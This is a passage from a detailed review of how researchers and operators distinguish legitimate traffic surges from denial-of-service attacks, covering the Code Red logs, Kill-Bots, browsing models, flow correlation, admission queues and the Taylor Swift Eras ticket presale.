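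The percentages for the attacks appear to have the wrong denominator. The log called creighton contains 225 clusters, of which 51 sent attack requests. Since 0.6% of 51 is less than one cluster, the figure can't be a share of the attacking clusters. If one cluster sent both kinds of request, then 225 − 51 + 1 = 175 clusters sent ordinary ones, and 1/175 is 0.6%. The other logs fit the same pattern:

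| Code Red log | Clusters with ordinary requests | Attacking clusters | Clusters with both | Published overlap | Overlap as a share of attacking clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| creighton | 175 | 51 | 1 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| fullnote | 89 | 28 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| rellim | 7 | 67 | 1 | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| spccctxus | about 1,529 | 186 | about 28 | 1.8% | about 15% |

The correction barely changes the overall range, but spccctxus, the busiest of the four sites, now has the highest overlap. Its count of attacking clusters may be wrong, because Jung and colleagues also say that 79% of those clusters had only one attacking client, which is impossible with 192 clients in 186 clusters.

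The ratio of a crowd's percentage to an attack's measures how strongly an old cluster indicates a crowd. With the published figures, an old cluster is about 3 times as likely in the television crowd as in the rellim attack (0.427/0.143), and 46 times as likely in the Chilean crowd as in the spccctxus attack (0.829/0.018). The corrected share for spccctxus lowers the second ratio to between 5 and 6 (0.829/0.15), and comparing the television crowd with the same attack gives about 3. The other three logs give higher ratios, but each depends on at most one matching cluster. A ratio of 3 to 6 is useful evidence but far from proof, and the chance that a surge is an attack also depends on how common attacks are.

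Attackers were also spread more thinly over networks than visitors. The television crowd had about 4 clients per cluster and the Chilean crowd 12. The largest Code Red log had 1.8, and 72% of its clusters contained just one infected machine. The smaller logs are weak evidence, because 28 or 51 clients would seem thinly spread in almost any case. The crowds' requests were also concentrated, with the busiest 10% of clusters sending 60% of the requests to the television site and 90% of those to the Chilean site.

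In both crowds, the average client sent requests more slowly than usual, probably because pages took longer to arrive. Machines in the largest Code Red log sent exactly three or six requests a minute throughout the surge. Jung and colleagues concluded that legitimate clients respond to a slow server and attackers don't. But the infected machines in that log sent only 3.2 requests each on average, so most seem to have sent three and moved on, which is hardly enough to show how they would react to a slow server. Their pace wasn't unusual either, since the average client in the television crowd sent 2.7 requests a minute over the 100 minutes. The password guessers were much easier to spot because they sent hundreds of requests a minute.

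The last difference was in the files requested. The crowds' requests roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most popular file gets about half as many requests as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. Code Red always requested the same file, and nearly all the password guesses went to two or three. *Flash Crowds & Denial of Service Attacks*, the slides for a talk by Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, adds that 61% of the television site's files and 82% of the Chilean site's files were requested only during the surges. A filter that blocked requests for unfamiliar pages would therefore have blocked many of the pages the crowds wanted. Many requests for the same few things don't prove an attack either, since the searches for Michael Jackson were nearly identical but legitimate.

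### Whom the rule turns away

The slides also set out a rule for overloaded servers. In quiet periods, the server keeps a list of the clusters that visit it. When its performance falls below a set level, it discards requests from clusters that aren't on the list. It also discards requests from clients whose request rate is far from the average, unless they are proxies.

The rule would have refused the 57.3% of clusters in the television crowd that were new, about 5,000 networks, and the 17.1% that were new in Chile, about 260. Jung and colleagues acknowledged that this is unfair to people on small networks. Someone at a small company whose colleagues had never opened the site would be refused, while a first-time visitor on a large provider's network would get in because another customer had visited before. The refused networks probably sent a minority of the requests. If the busiest 10% of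 clusters were all old, the new ones sent at most about 40% of the requests to the television site and 10% to the Chilean site.

A new cluster is weaker evidence of an attack than an old one is of a legitimate crowd. About 85% of the attacking clusters in the spccctxus log were new, so a new cluster was 1.5 times as likely in that attack as in the television crowd (0.85/0.573) and 5 times as likely as in the Chilean one (0.85/0.171). At the television site, the rule would have relied on clusters being new when most of the legitimate ones were new too.

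The authors defended the rule of admitting only requests from old clusters by arguing that an overloaded server has to refuse somebody. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 100 from a crowd and 100 from attackers. If it discards requests at random, it answers about 50 from the crowd. If 60% of the crowd's requests and 15% of the attackers' come from old clusters, the rule admits 60 and 15, which leaves room for 25 more. But if the crowd sends 150 requests a second and there is no attack, random discarding serves 100 of them and the rule only 90. Random discarding also lets people who were refused get through on a later try, while the rule keeps refusing the same networks.

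The rule might have worked fairly well for the first-time applicants on Australia's myGov. Most presumably connected through the same large providers as existing users, so their clusters would have been old. A filter based on individual addresses would have blocked many more of them. Jung and colleagues didn't report testing their rule on a log that mixed a crowd with an attack, so its real error rates are unknown.

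### Small sites, large attacks and home connections

Both crowds visited sites that already had an audience and could expect a surge. *Modelling Web-server Flash Events* (Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues, 2012) calls such surges predictable. It also describes unpredictable surges, such as the rush to Wikipedia after Steve Jobs's death, and secondary surges, which occur when a popular site links to a small one that had almost no traffic.

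A secondary crowd could easily fail the test of old clusters. The rellim site had received ordinary requests from only seven clusters, so if a popular news site had linked to it, nearly all the visitors would have come from new networks, as the worm's requests did. The low overlap at the smallest Code Red sites may therefore reflect the sites' obscurity as much as the attackers' behavior. The spccctxus log is a fairer comparison because that site had about as many known networks as the Chilean one. The attack's overlap there was about 15%, compared with the Chilean crowd's 83%.

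Modern floods are also much larger than the attacks in these logs. SecurityInfoWatch's *Sports betting platforms hit by spike in bot attacks* (2026) describes one that the security company DataDome recorded at a European betting site on June 10, 2026, the day before the soccer World Cup began. The attack sent 786,000 requests in 87 seconds and peaked at nearly 18,000 a second, almost three times the television crowd's peak. Its timing makes it harder to tell from legitimate traffic, since a betting site would expect a surge of real customers at the start of a World Cup.

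Whether old clusters are evidence of a crowd also depends on the kind of machine an attacker uses. Code Red infected web servers, which are often on company networks that may send few visitors to a site. An attacker who hijacks home computers or routers sends requests from the same consumer networks that the site's visitors use. If the attacking machines were spread over networks as the Chilean visitors were, about 83% of their clusters would be old, and an old cluster would no longer be evidence of a crowd. Attackers can also deliberately copy a crowd's behavior.

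Shared addresses cause the opposite problem. Many companies and internet providers put a large number of people behind one public address. Those people can look to a server like a single client sending requests at an impossible speed, and blocking that client shuts out all of them.

### Thousands of crowds on CoralCDN

A much larger collection of crowds came from CoralCDN, a free content delivery network that served copies of websites' files from machines around the world. In *Going Viral*, Wendell and Freedman (2011) searched four years of its logs, containing 33 billion requests, using a definition that a program could apply. A site's request rate had to exceed 2, 4 and 8 times its starting level after one, two and three intervals, respectively. It also had to rise above both 500 requests a minute and 15 times the site's average. They repeated the search with six interval lengths, from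 one minute to an hour, so the same surge could count more than once.

The search found 3,553 surges. In 1,052 of them, or 30%, all the requests came from fewer than ten addresses. Wendell and Freedman inspected some of these by hand and found misuse, including attempts to guess passwords, so they removed the whole group from most of their analysis. A definition based on volume had evidently picked up many surges that weren't crowds. Counting addresses couldn't exclude attacks from thousands of machines, and the researchers didn't try to identify any among the remaining 2,501 surges. De Paula, de Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting and Handling Flash-Crowd Events on Cloud Environments*, later objected that even exponential growth can come from an attack or from a steady rise in demand.

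The 2,501 surges suggest that the two crowds in the 2002 study weren't entirely typical. In a fifth of the surges, at least half the requests came from a single autonomous system (a group of networks under one operator), which resembles the concentration Jung and colleagues found. The others were less concentrated, and surges commonly involved hundreds of autonomous systems.

Some legitimate surges also began almost instantly. During one busy hour, the Boston Herald's website repeatedly redirected visitors to CoralCDN, probably because its own servers were overloaded. Requests to CoralCDN jumped suddenly three times, reaching rates of up to tens of thousands a minute. A monitor that treated an abrupt start as a sign of attack would have flagged all three jumps.

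A browser often sends a site the address of the page the visitor came from, and Wendell and Freedman used this to trace crowds to their source. The news-sharing site Digg supplied more than a third of the requests in 123 crowds, and Reddit did so in 20. But the eight common sources they listed account for at most 196 of the 2,501 surges, so an operator often couldn't have explained a surge by checking a few popular sites.

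The finding about old clusters was hard to test with CoralCDN's logs. Many websites used CoralCDN only now and then, so the logs didn't contain a continuous history of their visitors.

### A recorded attack and the 1998 World Cup

Jung and colleagues used private logs, which other researchers couldn't reuse. Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues (2011) used two public recordings instead in *Parametric Differences Between a Real-world Distributed Denial-of-Service Attack and a Flash Event*. They took the attack from a recording of an August 2007 flood, published by the research group CAIDA, and the crowd from the 1998 soccer World Cup website's logs during the semi-finals.

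Each address sent far more traffic in the attack than in the World Cup crowd. In ten minutes of the attack, 8,585 addresses sent an average of 8,675 packets each. In two hours of the World Cup, 41,566 addresses sent an average of 378 requests each. But the attack consisted of ping packets aimed at one machine, while the crowd sent web requests to a group of 33 servers, so an operator could have separated them by packet type alone. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledged that the two recordings were markedly different and planned to test their measures on more similar ones.

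Bhatia and colleagues' results on new addresses don't fit well with the Code Red logs. In the 2007 attack, a burst of new addresses appeared at the start and few followed, whereas the World Cup site kept receiving new visitors. The researchers attributed this to the limited number of machines an attacker controls. In the largest Code Red log, though, the surge grew because new networks kept joining. A worm that is still spreading can produce the steady stream of new addresses that the researchers associated with a crowd.

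Their finding about how unevenly requests are spread across clients agrees better with the earlier work. Fewer than 10% of the addresses sent over 90% of the World Cup requests, probably because some of them were proxies or programs that collect web pages. The attack's traffic was spread more evenly over its sources. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 2.53 for the crowd and 0.89 for the attack. Ordinary traffic in the 25 minutes before the attack was also uneven, but it came from only 183 addresses.

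Bhatia and colleagues mention an earlier automatic method that measured how similar traffic streams were to one another. On real recordings, it distinguished attacks from crowds with only about 65% accuracy.

### What newer detectors learn from

Many recent detectors use machine learning to distinguish harmful from harmless traffic, based on labeled examples. Several of the latest studies take those examples from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) uses the institute's collections from 2017, 2018 and 2019, and Li and colleagues use those from 2017, 2018 and 2023. These collections contain attacks and ordinary traffic but no labeled flash crowds, so a detector can score almost perfectly on them without having to tell a crowd from an attack.

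The 2019 collection also has about 880 attack records for every harmless one (50,006,249 against 56,863), according to *AI-Powered Hybrid Intrusion Detection Framework for Cloud Security Using Novel Metaheuristic Optimization* (2026). *Enhanced Multi-Class DDoS Attack Identification using a Meta-Learning Ensemble* (2026) reduces the imbalance by choosing about 48,000 records, divided equally among harmless traffic and three kinds of flood. Three quarters of that sample is still attack traffic, whereas most websites are under attack only a small part of the time.

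Researchers sometimes delete the evidence that would be most useful for recognizing a crowd. The first of those two studies describes removing internet addresses and times, partly so that a model can't memorize when the attacks happened. That is reasonable, but without addresses and times, a detector can't learn whether a network has visited before or whether its requests slow down when the server does.

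Li and colleagues tested how detectors cope with changes in harmless traffic. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. An existing detector, HyperVision, scored 0.967 on the 2017 collection but 0.272 when trained on one day's ordinary traffic and tested on traffic from a week later. The researchers think it mistook the changed traffic for attacks. Their own detector scored 0.982 in the same test. It looks for regular timing, long unbroken activity and repetitive requests, which are similar to the differences Jung and colleagues described. The test didn't include a crowd, which would change traffic much more than a week of ordinary drift.

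They also tested attackers that send requests slowly to avoid attention, and their detector scored 0.999. Each simulated attacker sent two requests a second, or 120 a minute, which is slow for an attacking program but about 45 times the average rate in the television crowd.

In *Pragmatic DDoS detection on AWS cloud with lightweight machine learning*, Molnar and Sabodashko (2025) sent artificial traffic, including a simulated crowd, to a small website on Amazon's cloud and counted requests, distinct addresses and errors each minute. In preliminary trials, models trained only on quiet traffic and attacks couldn't handle legitimate surges. The researchers then added the crowd to the training data and compared two models with a plain threshold of 500 requests a second. None of the three raised a false alarm.

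| Detector | Minutes detected of a known attack | Minutes detected of a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many combined decision trees) | 17 of 21 | 9 of 13 |
| Logistic regression (one weighted formula) | 20 of 21 | 0 of 13 |
| Plain threshold | 10 of 21 | 9 of 13 |

The lack of false alarms is weak evidence for the models, because they were tested on the same crowd they had trained on. The researchers had also built a difference into the data by having the artificial crowd come from many addresses and the known attack from few. The plain threshold did as well as the better model on the new attack. It also raised no alarm on the crowd, so the crowd never exceeded 500 requests a second. The television crowd of 2000 was more than 13 times as large at its peak, and the same threshold would have reported it as an attack.

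## Kill-Bots and attacks that imitate a crowd

The differences in server logs help only if attackers don't copy the behavior of a crowd. *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) deals with attackers who do. Such an attacker has thousands of hijacked machines, or bots, each send a modest number of ordinary requests. These requests "differ from the legitimate ones in intent but not in content", so neither their volume nor their wording identifies them as an attack.

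A Massachusetts businessman paid attackers to disable three competitors' websites. They began with a SYN flood. When that failed, they had more than 10,000 machines request large pictures, and the victim was reportedly offline for two weeks. In another attack, bots ran huge numbers of searches on the victim's own site. A search request is small but can make the server do a lot of work, so the attack might have barely shown up on a chart of incoming bytes.

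Kandula and colleagues built Kill-Bots, an addition to a web server's operating system that identifies bots by how they react to a puzzle. They considered several existing defenses inadequate. Blocking whole networks fails when the bots are spread around the world, and password checks can't protect the many sites that don't use passwords. Some defenses make each visitor's computer perform a hard calculation, which a botnet has plenty of computing power to do.

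### How Kill-Bots works

Kill-Bots activates only when the server is overloaded. On a server that normally runs at 40% of capacity, it might switch on when load reaches 70% and off when load falls to 50%.

While Kill-Bots is on, it sends each new visitor a CAPTCHA, a picture of distorted letters to type in. It then closes the connection without reserving memory for it, so bots that ignore the puzzle can't use up the server's memory as a SYN flood does. A visitor who answers correctly within four minutes gets a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The cookie lasts 30 minutes and allows at most eight requests at a time, which limits the damage if an attacker solves one puzzle and copies the cookie to many bots.

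Kill-Bots also counts the unsolved puzzles for each address. People who can't or won't solve the puzzle may reload the page a few times, but then they give up for a while. A bot has to keep sending requests to continue its attack, so its count keeps rising. At 32 unsolved puzzles, Kill-Bots starts to discard everything from that address. Once Kill-Bots stops finding new addresses to block, it also stops sending puzzles, so people who failed the puzzle can use the site even if the attack is still going on. Kill-Bots saves memory by having addresses share counters, so it can block an innocent visitor by accident. With 75,000 bots, the chance of this is about 2%.

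Sending puzzles takes server time too. A server that tests every newcomer may have no time left to serve the people who pass, while one that tests too few sits partly idle. Kill-Bots therefore tests each newcomer with probability α and ignores the rest. Let *T* be the share of the server's time needed to test every newcomer, and *S* the share needed to serve every legitimate visitor. If *T* + *S* is greater than 1, the best choice is α = 1 / (*T* + *S*). Otherwise the server can test every newcomer.

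Kandula and colleagues give the example of a server that can send 6,000 puzzles or 1,000 pages a second, with legitimate visitors using half its capacity. An attack of 4,000 requests a second makes *T* about 0.67, so α is 1 / (0.67 + 0.5), or 0.85. The table shows the results of their formulas for three attack rates, assuming that every real visitor solves the puzzle and that Kill-Bots hasn't blocked any addresses yet.

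| Attack requests per second | Legitimate demand served with no defense | With puzzles only | With puzzles and the best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 22% | 66% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 46% |

With 10,000 attack requests a second, a server that tests everyone does worse than one with no defense, because it spends all its time sending puzzles. In practice the server doesn't know *T* or *S*, so Kill-Bots measures the server's idle time every ten seconds and adjusts α to keep it idle about an eighth of the time.

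### How it performed

In the main test, 100 computers around the world simulated up to 25,600 bots attacking one server. Other machines simulated legitimate visitors by replaying the logs of two real websites, and the researchers assumed that 60% of these visitors would solve the puzzle. Kill-Bots kept response times normal during attacks of up to 6,000 requests a second, about 100 times the rate the same server could withstand without it.

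In one run, bots sent 4,000 requests a second. Response times recovered quickly, but the server delivered much less to legitimate visitors for several minutes, partly because 40% of them hadn't solved the puzzle. Ten minutes into the attack, Kill-Bots had blocked the bots and stopped sending puzzles, and the server was working almost as well as without an attack.

The researchers also simulated a flash crowd by replaying the logs at high speed, which raised the load from 300 to 2,000 requests a second. Kill-Bots nearly doubled the amount of useful data delivered and made responses about 100 times faster. It did this by turning more people away on arrival and giving the rest full service, whereas an unprotected server lets in more people than it can serve and then drops their requests partway through. The puzzles did not contribute to the improvement, since there were no bots to exclude.

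Kill-Bots can also tell a crowd from an attack. If the load is high but few addresses are accumulating unsolved puzzles, the surge is probably a crowd, and Kill-Bots can stop sending puzzles and just limit admissions. Clients' responses to the puzzles are more direct evidence than patterns in a server log, because the server prompts them instead of waiting for a difference to appear.

### What puzzles cost visitors

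Kandula and colleagues showed a puzzle to half the visitors to their research group's home page for several days to see how many people would solve it. Excluding known robots, 55% of clients solved it. The share among people is probably higher, since some of the clients that didn't solve it may also have been robots. Among visitors who looked at two or more pages, 74% solved it, but this may be too high, because people put off by the puzzle were less likely to reach a second page. The puzzle therefore probably turned away at least a quarter of the people who wanted to read the site.

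Shared addresses cause further errors. Kandula and colleagues wrote that sharing an address does no harm if everyone behind it is legitimate, but this conflicts with their assumption that 40% of people leave the puzzle unsolved. In the basic version, each puzzle sent adds one to an address's count and each correct answer subtracts one. If 80 people sharing an office address each received a puzzle and 32 left it unsolved, the count would reach 32 and Kill-Bots would block the whole office. The researchers also describe a version that subtracts more than one for each correct answer. Subtracting two would solve this problem, but Kill-Bots would then take longer to block bots behind a shared address.

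Kill-Bots can't distinguish a bot from a legitimate program that keeps retrying. The Pokémon GO app retried automatically, and an app like that can't solve distorted-picture puzzles, so it would soon reach 32 unsolved ones. Blocking it might end a retry storm but would also lock out the players. Kandula and colleagues assumed that most sites value human visitors much more than automated ones. That wouldn't be true of a site like the FCC's comment system, which has an interface meant for programs.

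The defense also depends on bots being unable to solve the puzzles. Djalaliev, Jamshed and colleagues (2008) already wrote that attackers frequently defeated CAPTCHAs, and added that some sites can't make the operating system changes that Kill-Bots requires. Widely available AI models can now read distorted text and identify objects in pictures, so a correct answer is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human. People who find the puzzles difficult still have to solve them, even though attackers may get through.

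Operators still use challenges. Code4Lib's *Blocking Bots*, a guide by library programmers, lists several tools for adding them to a site, including one described in a January 2025 post that uses Cloudflare's Turnstile. Turnstile mostly checks the visitor's browser in the background and seldom asks for more than a click. Such a challenge can stop simple programs, including some that collect pages for harmless purposes, but passing it doesn't prove that a person is present.

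### Models of how people browse

In *Modeling Human Behavior for Defense against Flash-Crowd Attacks*, Oikonomou and Mirkovic (2009) proposed three methods for identifying bots without asking visitors to do anything.

The first uses timing. It divides a visitor's clicks into sessions separated by pauses of more than 10, 60, 300 or 600 seconds, and measures the number of sessions, the length of the pauses and the speed of clicking. A program then learns which combinations are typical of people. Oikonomou and Mirkovic trained it on logs from five websites, with artificial bots added that clicked slowly and took breaks. The rates at which it mistook people for bots and bots for people were both mostly below 0.1%. In a crowd the size of the 34,349-client television audience, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would block about 34 clients, far fewer than a puzzle would block.

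False alarms were more common when the program was trained on a quiet site and then used to classify visitors to a busy one, such as the 1998 World Cup site. The researchers therefore recommended training it on a site's own past logs. But if a popular page suddenly sends a crowd to an obscure site, that site's past logs will show only light traffic. The published error rates may therefore understate the errors in such a surge, which is when a small site would need the method.

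The second method scores visitors by the links they follow. It uses old logs to estimate the probability that a visitor on a given page will follow each of its links. A visitor's score is the average of the probabilities for the links they followed, counting the first page as 1. Someone who follows a link that half of visitors choose and then one that 30% choose scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6. A bot that clicks at random mostly follows unpopular links, so its score keeps falling. In a test on one website, every legitimate visitor scored above 0.05, and 98.06% of the bots ended up below it.

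Those results look better than they are. Oikonomou and Mirkovic chose the 0.05 threshold after seeing the scores, which partly explains the absence of false alarms. The first page also contributes 1 to the total, so nobody can score below 0.05 until they have requested more than 20 pages. The simulated bots requested between 2 and 1,000 pages, with every length equally likely, so about 1.9% of them stopped at 20 or fewer, which accounts for nearly all of the 1.94% the method missed.

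A real crowd could also cause false alarms that this test couldn't reveal. The method gives a link a probability of zero if nobody followed it in the old logs, and visitors in both crowds that Jung and colleagues studied requested many files that nobody had requested before. People reading breaking news could therefore score as badly as bots, though only those who opened more than 20 pages would be at risk.

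The third method adds links that people can't see and treats anyone who follows one as a bot. If half of a page's links are invisible, a bot that picks links at random has a 99% chance of following one within seven clicks. Oikonomou and Mirkovic calculated this figure but didn't test the method on people. The method doesn't affect most visitors, but it might mistake blind people for bots if their software reads out the invisible links.

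### Similarity between traffic flows

Other researchers have looked for signs that many machines are running the same program. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Discriminating DDoS Attacks from Flash Crowds Using Flow Correlation Coefficient*, had routers count the packets going to an overloaded server every tenth of a second. Traffic arriving through two different routers gives two series of counts, *x* and *y*. Their similarity is

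Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²),

which is 1 if the series have exactly the same shape. The method also shifts one series in time to find the best match, because attack traffic may reach the two routers at different moments. If enough pairs of routers have similar traffic, it labels the surge an attack.

In laboratory tests with a real attack tool, the similarity stayed above 0.86 even when the researchers merged 60 delayed streams and added legitimate traffic half as strong as the attack. Traffic from the 1998 World Cup site scored below 0.3 when the series had at least 500 counts, so Yu and colleagues proposed 0.3 as the threshold. But they had only one log of that traffic, and compared different periods or matches. A working detector would compare parts of the same crowd arriving at the same time, and these could easily rise and fall together, for example after a goal.

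Another weakness of the formula is that it doesn't subtract the average from each series, so any two steady streams look alike. Counts of 90, 110 and 100 have a similarity of 0.99 with counts of 110, 95 and 100, although one rises where the other falls. A crowd that arrived at a steady rate could therefore look like an attack.

Later work supports the idea that attack flows resemble each other more than harmless ones do, but also shows its limits. *DoLLM* (2024) simulated an attack spread over many targets and found that 80% of the similarities between attack flows were above 0.95, while harmless flows were generally less alike. *DDoS Attacks with Randomized Traffic Innovation* (2016) points out that normal users' requests are also somewhat correlated. An earlier similarity test by Yu, Thapngam and colleagues (2009) reached only about 65% accuracy on real recordings.

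Measuring similarity doesn't inconvenience anyone, but it judges a whole stream of traffic and doesn't show which packets to discard. If an attack sends ten times as many packets as real visitors do, blocking the stream also discards the one packet in eleven that comes from a real visitor.

### Botnets and attacks have grown

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their method would fail against a botnet with as many active machines as a crowd has people, because each bot could then behave like one visitor. They left open whether anyone could assemble such a botnet. At the time, botnets had at most a few thousand machines active at once, while the World Cup site had hundreds of thousands of users. They also assumed that a single botnet carries out each attack. *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (2025) reports evidence that botnets may share machines or cooperate, which would mix traffic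 from different programs and make the attack traffic less uniform.

Oikonomou and Mirkovic made a similar assumption about size. They calculated that an attacker would need at least 25,000 bots to get past their timing method for ten minutes, and estimated that 99% of attacks used fewer than 20,000. They reached that estimate by dividing an attack rate of 200 megabits per second by 10 kilobits per second for each bot. Attacks are now far larger. Ihle and colleagues cite peaks of 7.3 and 29.7 terabits per second, reported by Cloudflare for the second and third quarters of 2025, and a peak of 15.72 terabits per second, reported by Microsoft that October. At 10 kilobits per second each, it would take nearly three billion bots to reach 29.7 terabits per second. Today's bots must therefore send much faster, and an attack's size in bits is a poor guide to the number of bots behind it.

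Attacks that large fill the network connection before requests reach the server, and Kandula and colleagues didn't design Kill-Bots to stop them. They also typically last only tens of seconds to several minutes. The flood of requests against a European betting site in June 2026 lasted 87 seconds. If its 786,000 requests had come from as many machines as Kandula and colleagues simulated, each machine would have sent about 31, but Kill-Bots blocks an address only after 32 unsolved puzzles. Kill-Bots' limit on admissions could still have helped, because it takes effect without identifying any bots.

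### Limiting admissions without finding the cause

An operator can protect an overloaded server without first deciding whether it faces a crowd or an attack, because the server must refuse some requests either way. *Flash Crowd Mitigation via Adaptive Admission Control Based on Application-Level Observations* (Chen and Heidemann, 2005) presents NEWS, a system that does this at a router in front of the server. NEWS measures how fast the server's responses travel, especially over the fastest tenth of connections, which slow down most when there is congestion. It raises an alarm only when responses slow down while requests are increasing. It then limits the number of new requests it lets through and keeps adjusting the limit.

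In a simulation based on World Cup traffic, NEWS detected the crowd after 20 seconds and discarded 32% of requests. Response packet loss fell from 25% to 2%, and the fastest connections sped up from 58 to 90 kilobits per second. Checking more often made it less reliable. In an experiment with real machines, a version that checked every 16 seconds raised an alarm four minutes before the crowd arrived, then set its limit too low and discarded about 65% of connections. Refused visitors also retried, which raised incoming requests by 44%.

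Chen and Heidemann left attacks for future work, and limiting admissions is weak against them. If bots send nine out of ten requests and the router chooses at random, real visitors get only a tenth of the places. They may also wait indefinitely, since the router chooses at random again each time they retry.

Kung, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *A Practical System for Guaranteed Access in the Presence of DDoS Attacks*, addressed this by having the server favor visitors who have waited longest. Their RainCheck Filter gives each refused visitor a "raincheck", an unforgeable digital ticket that records the time of their first request. The browser stores the ticket and automatically returns with it a few seconds later. If the server is still full, it renews the ticket with the original time, so the visitor keeps their place. Each client can have only one request accepted per period, and sending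 more requests doesn't improve its position. Return times are random, which prevents synchronized retries like those that hit Pokémon GO. Commercial waiting rooms for ticket sales also hold visitors in a queue.

Kung and colleagues simulated 100,000 people arriving over 100 seconds at a server that could handle 200 requests a second. Without protection, some people got in immediately while most waited a long time. With rainchecks, the server handled people almost exactly in order of arrival. Rainchecks don't add capacity, so when the last person arrived, about 80,000 others were still waiting, and that person's turn came about 400 seconds later.

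They also simulated 10,000 people competing with up to 200,000 bots. The longest waits were much shorter than on an unprotected server or on one that made computers solve calculations. But the guaranteed maximum wait increases with the total number of clients, including bots. Even a perfect queue would need 17.5 minutes to serve 210,000 clients once. Kung and colleagues proved a looser limit for their own system. It would be nearly an hour and a half if visitors renewed their tickets every five seconds, though waits in the simulation stayed below that. A known wait is easier to bear than an uncertain one, but the researchers also cite a survey in which more than half of online shoppers abandoned sites that took over three seconds to load.

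The guarantee is fair only if the server can tell one client from another. If it counts each address as a client, everyone in an office with a shared address gets a single place in the queue. If it counts accounts, an attacker can create thousands of them. Kung and colleagues suggest making accounts harder to create by requiring a CAPTCHA or a text message, which brings back the problem of telling people from programs. They also suggest dividing capacity among networks according to how much each normally uses the site. Like Jung and colleagues' rule, this favors networks with many past visitors.

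## Ticket sales, where fans and bots arrive together

When a queue gives each client one place, people can gain more places by pretending to be several clients. Ticket brokers have a strong financial reason to do this because they buy tickets to popular events, often with automated programs, and resell them at a profit. Unlike denial-of-service attackers, brokers need the site to keep working, but traffic from their bots can still overload it.

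### Who came to the Eras presale

On November 15, 2022, Ticketmaster opened a presale for Taylor Swift's Eras tour. It used its Verified Fan system, in which people register in advance and only those the company selects can buy. Ticketmaster later said that more than 3.5 million people had registered. It sent access codes to about 1.5 million of them and put the other 2 million on a waiting list. In earlier sales, about 40% of invited fans had bought tickets, usually about three each. At that rate, 1.5 million invited fans would buy 1.8 million tickets. Ticketmaster sold just over 2 million that day, only slightly more than expected from past sales.

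Far more people came than Ticketmaster had invited. The Record's *Senators slam Ticketmaster for reporting just one bot case to FTC* cites company data showing 14 million fans and "more than 3 billion bots" tried to reach the site. The bot figure almost certainly counts requests, since Ticketmaster reported 3.5 billion total requests, four times its previous peak. If so, bots sent at least 86% of the requests, and the average fan sent fewer than 36.

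The total doesn't prove that bots were there. Divided among 14 million people, 3.5 billion requests is 250 each. A browser that checked its place in line every 30 seconds would send 240 in two hours, and loading a single page can take dozens. The evidence for bots is therefore Ticketmaster's own sorting of the traffic, and the company keeps its method secret. Its parent company, Live Nation, explained in *Written Questions for the Record from Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2023) that publishing the method would help people evade it. That is a reasonable concern, but without the method, outsiders can't check whether the 14 million fans include bots or the 3 billion bot requests include some from fans.

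All these figures come from Ticketmaster. The disruption is beyond dispute, since the company admitted that about 15% of interactions on the site had problems. Court filings support the general claim that brokers buy in bulk. But Ticketmaster is the only source for the share of Eras traffic that came from bots.

### Which part of the system failed

Invited fans logged in to join the queue, then had to enter their codes to complete a purchase. The code check failed for some of them, and they lost tickets already in their carts. Ticketmaster slowed some sales and postponed others to keep its systems stable.

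The company's explanation changed over the next three months. In November it blamed both bots and fans without codes. At a Senate hearing on January 24, 2023, Live Nation's president, Joe Berchtold, said bot traffic had been three times the previous record. He added that for the first time in 400 Verified Fan sales, bots had attacked the access code servers. In February Live Nation called that attack the main cause and said its engineers had stopped it within hours.

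The later explanation fits the errors fans saw. It also fits the design of the sale, because fans without invitations couldn't enter the queue and so had no reason to reach the code check. But invited fans whose codes failed would surely have tried again, adding load to the same servers. Measuring how much of the load came from these retries would require the server logs.

Live Nation conceded that fewer fans would have been affected if it had staggered the sales. For Beyoncé's next tour, Ticketmaster divided registration into groups of cities, and Live Nation reported a successful sale even though demand in some cities exceeded supply by more than 800%. Staggering reduces the peak whether the traffic comes from fans or bots. Ticket sellers can do this because they choose when their surges begin, which Google News couldn't do when Michael Jackson died.

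### Why one label doesn't fit

Ticketmaster knew when the Eras surge would come and could have used an event calendar to include it in a traffic forecast. It also knew that both fans and bots would try to buy tickets. It needed to decide which requests to serve, because treating the whole surge as a flash crowd would have let the bots in, and treating it as an attack would have shut out the fans.

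In a ticket sale, fans' requests can look like an attack, as the searches for Michael Jackson did, and a careful broker's orders can look ordinary. In August 2025 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the firm bought at least 379,776 tickets in 107,265 purchases over 14 months. That is an average of about 3.5 tickets per purchase, close to the three that a typical Verified Fan buys.

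For one Swift concert, the firm allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. The limit was six per buyer, and the accounts averaged 5.6, so each account could have stayed within the limit. The bulk purchase is visible only if someone links the accounts.

Real people opened some of those accounts. According to the FTC, the firm's flyers offered people $5 to open an account and another $5 to $20 each time they received a Verified Fan code. A test for humans doesn't stop this, because a human did sign up. Live Nation told the senators that brokers were recruiting people on a small scale and that it didn't think this affected many tickets. The complaint lists 2,280 tickets to 38 Swift concerts, about 0.1% of the 2.4 million sold for the tour by the time of Ticketmaster's statement, but that counts only one broker. The FTC doesn't say in which sale the firm bought them.

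Berchtold told the Senate that the bots in the Eras presale hadn't gotten any tickets. That may be true of the programs that attacked the code servers, but brokers with valid codes could still have bought tickets. When a senator asked how many tickets bots usually get, Live Nation answered that "it is not possible to know".

Ticketmaster's best evidence is indirect. It said that less than 5% of the Eras tickets had appeared on resale sites, compared with 20–30% for popular shows that don't use Verified Fan. But the company published the Eras figure months before the first concert, when brokers may still have been waiting to list their tickets. Artists also choose whether to use Verified Fan, so the two groups of shows may differ in other ways.

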